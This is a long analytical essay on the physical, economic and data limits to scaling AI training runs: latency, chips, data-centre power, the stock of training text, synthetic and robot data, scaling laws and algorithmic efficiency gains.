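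Distance between data centres adds little delay. If a developer connected data centres across the United States with an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, a signal would take 55 milliseconds to go around, because light in fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space. Each update requires two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day training run could still fit in 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

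The amount of data to send is a bigger problem than the distance. If a model has 16 trillion parameters, passing its updates through a single present-day network switch would take about five seconds each time and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected such links to allow at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. EPRI reports that developers have synchronised training between sites 15 to 50 miles apart, so a cross-country run would still be a large step.

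### Later projections

Epoch AI updated its outlook in 2025 with *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. The report projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, and that the cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion. It found no single compelling reason for the trend to end before 2030. It listed a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

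The report's growth rates imply that the trend can't last much longer than that. It projected that the compute of the largest runs would grow four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips would grow only 2.3-fold. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5 percent of the stock while it was under way. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year, that share would roughly double each year and reach about 70 percent after five years. After that, the largest run could grow only about as fast as the stock, unless developers ran it for longer.

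EPRI estimated that the largest individual training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025, compared with 22 megawatts for GPT-4. It projected that they would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. If power kept growing at its past rate of 2.2-fold a year, it would reach 5 to 8 gigawatts by 2030. It could grow even faster because developers have less room to make runs longer. Leading runs already last more than 100 days, and a year-long run would produce a model built on year-old methods.

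### Construction by late 2026

By late 2026, chip production was ahead of what the 2024 projection required. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

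Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a world stock of chips equivalent to about 100 million H100s by 2030, of which one developer might get a fifth. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during that year, so about 13 million were new. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add another 34 million. Even if sales then stopped growing, the total would pass 100 million in 2028. Chips wouldn't have to improve further, as long as factories kept up their output.

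The largest single sites have grown even faster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The rate is uncertain because there are only ten data points, and simulations of the measurement error gave growth of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The record holder is Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee run by SpaceXAI, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that it would have 1.4 million in 2026.

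Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Around the turn of 2028, two sites with the equivalent of about 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100s should bring the size of the largest site back to its trend. Dettmers forecast that scaling would end around 2026 or 2027. A year without a much larger site might seem to confirm this, even though companies were already building sites more than three times as large as Colossus 2. The companies could still delay or cancel those sites.

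Ranking data centers by power capacity puts a different site first, because some chips use less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists an Amazon site in New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Single campuses have thus entered the 1-to-5-gigawatt range that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

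The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, and the record for computing doubles faster, every seven months, because chips are also improving. If chips stopped improving while power kept growing at the same rate, single-site computing would grow 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The record would then take three and a half years, instead of two and a half, to reach 18 times the size of Colossus 2, which is roughly the size needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

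Spending has grown along with construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimated that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of US economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure, and puts investment in data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4 percent of output in the first quarter, twice the earlier level. Epoch AI also expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding.

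A case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in computing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. But spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. If the Carnegie Endowment's 2 percent doubled every year, it would reach 16 percent in 2029. Companies could sustain that only if AI had begun to increase output on a similar scale.

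### Whether electricity is the main bottleneck

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that electricity limits American AI more than chips or data do. Its report, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, focuses on "speed-to-power", or how quickly a new data centre can get electricity. Anthropic expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

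Power supply is already tight in parts of the United States. Works in Progress, a magazine, reports that the operator of the main Texan grid expects too little supply to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers could take two years to arrive.

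Epoch AI nonetheless considers power less of a bottleneck than people think. Its *AI energy use* summarises a December 2025 newsletter in which Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain make this argument.

The cost figures in the 2024 study are good evidence for this view. A gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 if it captures its carbon dioxide. Enough H100s to use one kilowatt cost about $17,000. Even if AI developers had to pay for all the new power plants and their fuel, their hardware costs would rise by only about 20 percent, or 40 percent by 2030 because each dollar will by then buy chips that use more power. A company with that much money in idle chips can afford to pay well above the normal price for electricity.

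A data centre company can avoid some of the delays in connecting to the grid by generating power on site. When xAI expanded its first data centre in Memphis in 2025, it ran gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses, which would use several gigawatts each, plan to build their own power systems without connecting to the grid. Some of these campuses may never be built.

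Gas plants and solar farms can be ready in less than two years, about as long as data centres take. The United States added 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010, so expansion on this scale has a precedent. But more gas plants need more pipelines, which NextEra's chief executive considers an obstacle. Epoch AI wrote that supplying much more than 100 gigawatts would take unprecedented effort.

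Data centres could also use the existing grid more flexibly. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts without new power plants if the new users reduced their demand for 0.25 percent of the year, or about 22 hours, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. This is more than the 50 gigawatts Anthropic expects the industry to need, but it is spread over the whole country, and a data centre still needs a connection where the capacity is. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* adds that companies can move some inference work to regions with spare electricity, although data centres still need steady power.

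Events in 2025 favour Epoch AI's position. AI data centres worldwide reached about 30 gigawatts of capacity by the end of that year. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, so its share was probably more than 20 gigawatts. In 2024 Epoch AI had expected American AI data centres to reach 30 gigawatts only by 2030. The comparison is rough, because EPRI put American capacity at only 5 gigawatts as late as August 2025. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also identify packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottlenecks in chip production that year, which suggests that developers would have had more computing if manufacturers had produced more of both.

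After touring China's AI centres, an observer quoted by Fortune (2025) reported that people there treat electricity as a solved problem. But China is short of good chips, so it still has only about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's data on supercomputers. A large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Power shortages can determine where companies build data centers, and they can delay individual sites by years. But since electricity is cheap compared with the chips it powers, a shortage is more likely to slow the growth of computing than to end it.

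### From 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The largest run listed in *Power & grid demand*, a page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, is Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be 400 times as large. The time needed to get there is the logarithm of 400 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Counting from mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4, this gives:

| Growth per year | What that rate corresponds to | Years needed | Date |
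|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The upper end of recent growth in training compute | 3.7 | Spring 2029 |
| 4.2-fold | The trend in the largest runs since 2018 | 4.2 | Autumn 2029 |
| 2.5-fold | Recent growth in sales of AI computing power | 6.5 | Early 2032 |
| 2-fold | Doubling expenditure without better chips | 8.6 | Early 2034 |

If nobody had exceeded Grok 4's training compute by the end of 2026, even fivefold growth a year from then on would not reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP until the autumn of 2030. Developers don't always disclose enough to estimate their compute, so it isn't possible to tell from public information whether anyone has exceeded Grok 4's.

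A cluster equivalent to 20 million H100s would finish the run in 145 days, using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. Manufacturers had sold about that many worldwide by the end of 2025. At the 20 percent utilization that Dan Fu reports for some leading runs, the run would take 290 days.

Colossus 2 uses about 860 watts for the equivalent of one H100. At that rate, the cluster would need 17 gigawatts for its hardware and roughly 21 with cooling. That total is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of 6 gigawatts, which assumes better chips and a longer run. The cluster would need seven or eight sites the size of the largest one under construction.

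At $30,000 each, 20 million H100s would cost $600 billion. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 2.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at that price, which reduces the cost to about $210 billion. This is close to the estimate in *AI in 2030* and about a third of what the largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Gas plants for 21 gigawatts would add $19 billion, or about $50 billion with carbon capture. The electricity for 145 days would cost about $6 billion at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres typically pay. The owner could use the cluster for other work afterwards, so if the chips last five years, this run accounts for only $17 billion of their price.

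The largest companies could therefore afford a run of this size even with 2025 chips, but they could not afford another 400-fold increase. Without better chips, the cluster for that larger run would cost $84 trillion, more than the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn in a year. The run would need 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, near the top of the range for the latency wall, so cost would limit scaling before latency did. If chips stop improving, Dettmers's rule about exponential costs does set a limit, but in the early 2030s rather than in 2026 or 2027.

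### Physics, lead times and choices

Some of the delays behind the latency wall come from the speed of light, which is fixed, but most come from the design of chips and networks. Engineers can reduce these delays by connecting more GPUs directly, using faster communication software or building models with fewer layers. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of performance.

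Shortages of memory, chip packaging and electricity occur mostly because new supply takes time to arrive. Companies can shorten these shortages by ordering early, paying more or generating their own power. Building transmission lines is harder to speed up because it requires political approval as well as money.

Long lead times can slow growth even when every project succeeds. Epoch AI argues that investors would finance a tenfold increase in compute, see whether the larger model earns back its cost, and then decide on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if each step takes two years, but only 2.2-fold if larger projects take three years to build.

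Developers also choose how much of their computing to use for training. *Power & grid demand* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of what it had used for the earlier GPT-4.5, so it clearly had the capacity for a larger run. Serving users also takes computing that could go to training, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, so they could expand for a while by taking over capacity from others.

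Governments can stop data centre construction, though according to a headline in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, lawsuits already challenge such moratoria as unconstitutional. A developer can also pause its own training because it considers its models unsafe. If its compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, a six-month pause leaves it a factor of 2.2 below schedule. It may catch up quickly, because chip production and data centre construction continue during the pause. A longer pause that all developers joined could hold back training for years. That would delay what classical computers achieve, but it wouldn't support Dettmers's claim that they can't match people.

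## Whether training data will run out

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require enough data as well as enough chips and electricity. With more computing power, a developer can train a larger model, which can represent more patterns, but no model can learn a pattern that is missing from its training data. If the amount of data stays fixed, each increase in the model's size eventually helps less than the one before.

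### How much text a model needs

The usual rule of thumb for balancing model size and data comes from the AI company DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two. They concluded that developers should double the number of tokens whenever they double the number of parameters, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and used the same amount of computing but a quarter of the data.

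Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With D = 20N, this becomes C = 120N². A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore have about 4 × 10¹³ parameters and 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 800 trillion. The amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so a fourfold increase in compute requires twice as much data. The ratio stays at about 20 because larger models and larger datasets reduce errors at nearly the same rate, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. But the largest model in the 2022 experiments had 16 billion parameters, and this calculation extends the rule to one 2,500 times larger.

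Many developers use far more data than they would under the rule. The table combines figures from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* with ratios calculated from each model's size and either its training data or its compute.

| Model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Gopher | about 1 |
| Chinchilla | 20 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 40 |
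| Qwen2-72B | 96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 1,900 |

The rule minimises the cost of training but doesn't account for the cost of inference. A smaller model trained on more data can be just as good and cost less to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that recent models with downloadable weights had about 20 times as much data per parameter as the rule recommends, and that the ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At 400 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 3,700 trillion tokens. The largest models tend to be closer to the rule's 20 tokens per parameter, because the extra training costs more for them.

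Developers can also use fewer tokens per parameter than the rule sets. With only 400 trillion tokens, they could spend 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training a model with 8 × 10¹³ parameters, or about five tokens per parameter. The model would be worse than one with the ideal ratio and more expensive to run, but the shortage of data would not prevent developers from training it.

### How much text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates how much public text people have written. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, the paper estimates a total of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

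They judged that only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to train on without much loss of performance, and that training on that part repeatedly would be equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. The resulting stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, that is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the size that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

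Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of text was growing by at most 10 percent. Villalobos and colleagues expected datasets to reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers used five times the recommended data per parameter, datasets would reach that size about a year earlier.

The same group had earlier forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. That proved too pessimistic, probably in part because developers learned to filter ordinary web pages so well that the filtered pages could replace books and other curated sources.

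The updated forecast has held up better so far. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A year later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), or about 2.4 times as many, although Qwen3's data included some machine-written text. If datasets keep growing at that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in early 2028. For the stock to run out in 2026, a developer would have to train on about ten times as much text as Alibaba did. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their datasets, so this can't be ruled out, but the middle of the forecast looks more likely than its early end.

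Some kinds of text are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English.

More text exists outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a thousand trillion tokens, but using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy. Using all of this text would delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers could also hire people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

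### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to get more out of scarce text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much each pass is worth. A model that read 44 billion tokens four times had an error only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted the formula

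D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. R* came out at about 15. Four passes over a trillion tokens are then worth 3.7 trillion new tokens, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 trillion. Even an unlimited number of passes would be worth no more than 16 trillion.

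This formula overestimates the benefit of many passes because it implies that extra repetition never does harm. A model eventually starts to memorise its training text, and its predictions on new text get worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this overfitting. The penalty rises faster than the number of repetitions and is higher for large models and small datasets. Past a certain point, developers do better with a larger model and fewer passes. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for example, a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes beat one with 950 million parameters and seven.

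Better training methods can delay overfitting. Weight decay, for example, keeps pulling the parameters towards zero so that the model relies less on accidental details in the data. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, combined weight decay with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.2 times as much data to do equally well, even with unlimited computing. They used only 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of Qwen3's data, but their fitted trends suggest that the gain persists with more data.

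Some of these methods are slow. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches help because they make each update noisier, which seems to discourage memorisation. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion training tokens, reducing the batch size raised the number of useful passes over the data from 8 to 20. Further changes, such as cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, raised it to 32. But smaller batches require more updates, which must run one after another. Min extrapolates that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion different tokens this way could take more than 20 years, however many chips were available. Larger batches would shorten the training but lose some of the benefit.

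*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixtures of experts, which use only part of the model for each token, overfit more on repeated text than ordinary models do. The estimate of 400 trillion usable tokens already includes several passes over the data, so only further improvements in training on repeated text would add to it.

### Machine-written text

Language models can produce almost any amount of text. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model's output contains the model's mistakes and leaves out much of what is rare.

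When each new model learns only from text generated by the previous one, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic over several generations, a process researchers call model collapse. For example, if a word makes up one in a million words of human text, a million-word sample from a model that imitates human text perfectly has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A second model trained only on that sample may never produce the word, so a third model can't learn it either. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments that show this effect, and others in which mixing human text with the generated text reduced it. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger when developers replace human text with generated text rather than add to it.

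A model can also rewrite existing web pages in clearer or more varied forms. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites the BeyondWeb project, which reported 7.7 times faster training with rephrased pages. Rephrasing helps a model learn what a page contains, but it can't add facts that the page and the rewriting model both lack.

Epoch AI calculated how much compute it might take to generate an entire training set with an older model, if the new model has ten times the older one's training compute. Step-by-step reasoning could make the older model's output good enough, but would take about ten times as much compute per token. Generating a token then takes about 20 FLOP for each of the older model's parameters (2 × 10). The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it on that token takes about 19 FLOP per parameter of the older model (6 × 3.2). Generating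 the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on them, which doubles the total. A developer could supply that much compute, but in 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for the largest models. The calculation also assumes that step-by-step reasoning improves every kind of text, including kinds in which nobody can easily tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

### Images and video

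Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. An efficient encoding might represent each image or second of video with the equivalent of 22 text tokens, or about 400 trillion tokens in total. If as useful as text, these tokens could roughly double the available data. Villalobos and colleagues nevertheless concluded that images and video would not prevent a shortage.

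Neither estimate is firm, because the number of tokens depends on the encoding. Some models use 1,024 tokens per image, which would raise the token count for the same pictures almost 50-fold without adding any information. The value of such data depends on how much a model learns from it. Training on images clearly helps a model understand images, and combining speech with text has improved some models, but Epoch AI found little research on whether pictures improve a model's reasoning in words.

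Video is also harder to learn from than text. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that words already carry meaning, while a single pixel means almost nothing. A model that predicts every pixel uses much of its computation on details such as the flicker of leaves. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that some properties of objects can't be learned from footage. For instance, a film of someone lifting a box doesn't record how heavy the box felt.

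### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics, programming and games, a computer can generate its own training data and check it. A model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards rather than by copying examples. AlphaZero learned this way by playing against itself. AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from computer-generated examples.

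The supply of human text does not limit this method, but the method needs a great deal of computing. A model learning to predict text learns from every token, whereas an attempt at a problem may run to 10,000 tokens and the only feedback is whether the answer was right. DeepMind spent about 100 times as much computing on generating games for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as on training the network. The model must also succeed occasionally to learn. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, but if it succeeds only once in a billion, it will probably learn nothing. Developers therefore need problems of suitable difficulty as well as a reliable way to test the answers.

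Many fields have no such test. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a eulogy is moving or a manager was right to promote someone. Other answers can be checked, but doing so is expensive or slow. Finding out whether a new drug works, for example, takes years of trials on patients.

Developers can use another model to judge answers. Epoch AI argues that judging is often easier than producing, since reviewing a research paper takes less skill than writing one, and that language models judge about as well as people in some fields. But when the judge makes mistakes, training also rewards bad answers that the judge rates highly, so more computing raises the score without improving the work. Success in mathematics and programming is therefore good evidence that data need not limit machines in those fields, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of therapy or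 management.

### How much less people need

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million words by the age of 20, or roughly 270 million tokens. Qwen3's training data contained about 130,000 times as many. The gap remains very large even if the daily figure is doubled or halved. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Qwen3 covers 119 languages and far more subjects than any person knows, but a person learns to speak, reason and hold a job from a tiny fraction as much text.

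Some researchers conclude from this that current methods lack something essential. They argue that more data only hides the weakness, which reappears wherever data is scarce or circumstances change. For example, few therapy sessions are recorded because they are private, and most business negotiations leave no transcript. A new employee can still learn such work from a few examples and some advice.

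Methods are improving. *EMO* (2026) reports that a model with a few design changes, trained on 1 trillion tokens, consistently outperformed an older model trained on 5 trillion tokens of the same data. But closing a 130,000-fold gap would take more than seven independent, compounding fivefold gains.

Others argue that people don't learn from so little, because evolution and the senses supply the rest. Visual input can be roughly compared with training data by counting it in tokens. A person awake for 16 hours a day sees for about 420 million seconds in 20 years, which is 9 billion tokens at 22 tokens per second, or 430 billion at 1,024. Even the higher figure is about 1/80 the size of Qwen3's dataset. These rates come from how compactly software can store pictures, so they may miss much of what a child learns by looking and touching. But people blind from birth also learn to speak and reason,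 so a lack of visual data can't be the main reason that models need more training data than people.

Humans inherit the results of billions of years of evolution through a genome of about 3 billion letters. At two bits per letter, that is less than a gigabyte, while 36 trillion tokens at two bytes each take up about 72 terabytes. A genome this small can't hold a large store of facts, but it could hold a good way of learning and a set of useful expectations about objects and people. If so, the two explanations largely agree, because evolution would have supplied what current methods are missing. They differ mainly on whether engineers can find it without repeating evolution's long search.

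The gap doesn't prevent machines from outcompeting people where data are plentiful. One training run can serve millions of copies, so inefficient learning matters less than it would for a person. A model already trained on a lot of text may also need less data to learn a new subject. When Kim and colleagues trained such a model further on mathematical text, their best method did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard one did with 73 billion. But 4 billion tokens is about 15 times what a person reads and hears in 20 years, on all subjects.

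### The price of robot data

A rough calculation can test Dettmers's claim that robot data cost too much to collect. No ready-made collection of robot data is comparable to the web. People often gather such data by guiding a robot through a task while the robot records camera images and its own movements.

Whether recording robot data costs too much depends on how many hours a robot needs. If it needs as much data as Qwen3, and each second of recording counts as 22 tokens, that would take about 450 million hours. At an assumed $50 an hour for an operator and a robot together, the recordings would cost $23 billion, and about 230,000 people would have to work full-time for a year to make them. That cost is about a ninth of the $210 billion of chips needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the price alone doesn't show that robot data are out of reach.

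The estimate could be far off in either direction. A robot might need much less data if it started from a model that had already learned about objects from text and video. Simulated robots can also practise cheaply and check their own success, though simulations reproduce friction and soft materials poorly. Robots in paid use would collect more data, with customers covering part of the cost. But someone first has to build those robots, and they must be useful enough for people to buy before the data exist, an objection Nautilus makes to a similar plan.

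Dettmers's other reason is that the physical world is too complex in its details, a problem that is harder to solve with money. A robot that trains for a thousand hours in one kitchen learns little about the drawers, pans and floors of another. If robots generalise as poorly as he expects, operators would have to record in a huge variety of homes and workplaces, and the number of hours could rise well beyond 450 million. Far fewer hours might be enough if robots can apply most of what they learn in one place to others.

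## What more computing buys

Dettmers argues that linear progress needs exponentially more resources. If he is right, each addition of chips, electricity and data would bring developers less progress than the last, even if they could get as much as they wanted. But his rule can hold for some measures of progress and not others, and some progress doesn't come from scale.

### The scaling law

As training compute grows, a language model's error falls along a smooth curve that developers can fit with a formula:

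error = floor + A / compute^a

The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word a person will write. The rest is reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments imply that *a* is only about 0.15 for language models. Halving the reducible error therefore takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute. Halving it again takes about 10,000 times the original amount.

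On this measure, Dettmers's rule understates how fast the required compute grows. Lowering the reducible error from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies the compute by 7, going from 0.3 to 0.2 multiplies it by another 15, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies it by another 100. Each equal reduction therefore requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would remove about 59 percent of the reducible error if nothing else changed.

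### Small errors and long tasks

People want finished work from a model rather than word predictions, and a small fall in its error rate can make a large difference to how much it finishes. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that errs on 2 percent of steps finishes 13 percent of such jobs. At 1 percent it finishes 37 percent, and at 0.1 percent it finishes 90 percent. Halving the error rate from 2 to 1 percent also doubles the length of job the model can finish half the time, from 34 steps to 69.

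No theory yet converts a model's average prediction error into a success rate on a given job, so researchers have to measure the connection after the fact. The average covers every token, and most tokens are easy, such as the end of a common phrase. The few tokens that determine whether a proof works barely affect the average. Models can also notice and correct mistakes, so a wrong token doesn't always ruin the result.

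*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives one such measurement. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in one family share the same training methods. The horizon grew roughly as compute^0.45, so a hundredfold increase in compute would make it about eight times longer. Extrapolating from the 100-step example would give only a doubling.

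The fit isn't decisive, because it rests on 30 data points from two families, many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the curve flattened somewhat at the largest sizes. But if it is even roughly right, Dettmers's rule is too pessimistic when progress is measured by task length. Task length doubles whenever compute grows about 4.6-fold, so exponential growth in resources produces exponential growth in task length. Progress is still linear if each doubling counts as one step. Whether going from one-week to two-week tasks is worth more than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks depends on the value of the work, which scaling laws don't measure.

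### The same capability for less compute

Compute for the largest runs has grown 4.2-fold a year. With the 0.45 exponent, that growth alone would make the time horizon 1.9 times longer each year. But between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The difference comes mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient while compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

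Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the gain at roughly three- to fourfold a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), starts from the falling price of running models that anyone can download, then removes the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got higher figures by comparing models across many tests. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

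| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training on text, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | about 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of many benchmarks | 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models that match earlier ones with less compute | 2- to 400-fold, median about 10-fold |
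| MIRI | The most efficient models at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Part of the spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI asks how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. The later model can learn from the earlier one's answers, which is called distillation. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it helps much less with reaching abilities that no model has yet.

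Data are also scarce, because companies often don't publish their training compute. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that single comparison over a year would give a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho adds that his own statistical work assumed every company's methods were equally good. Whitfill has argued that, without this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess is still about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

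The source of the gains matters as much to Dettmers's argument as their size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same error, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of the saving came from the switch to transformers and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. A company that adopted both and then trained larger models each year would appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without inventing anything else.

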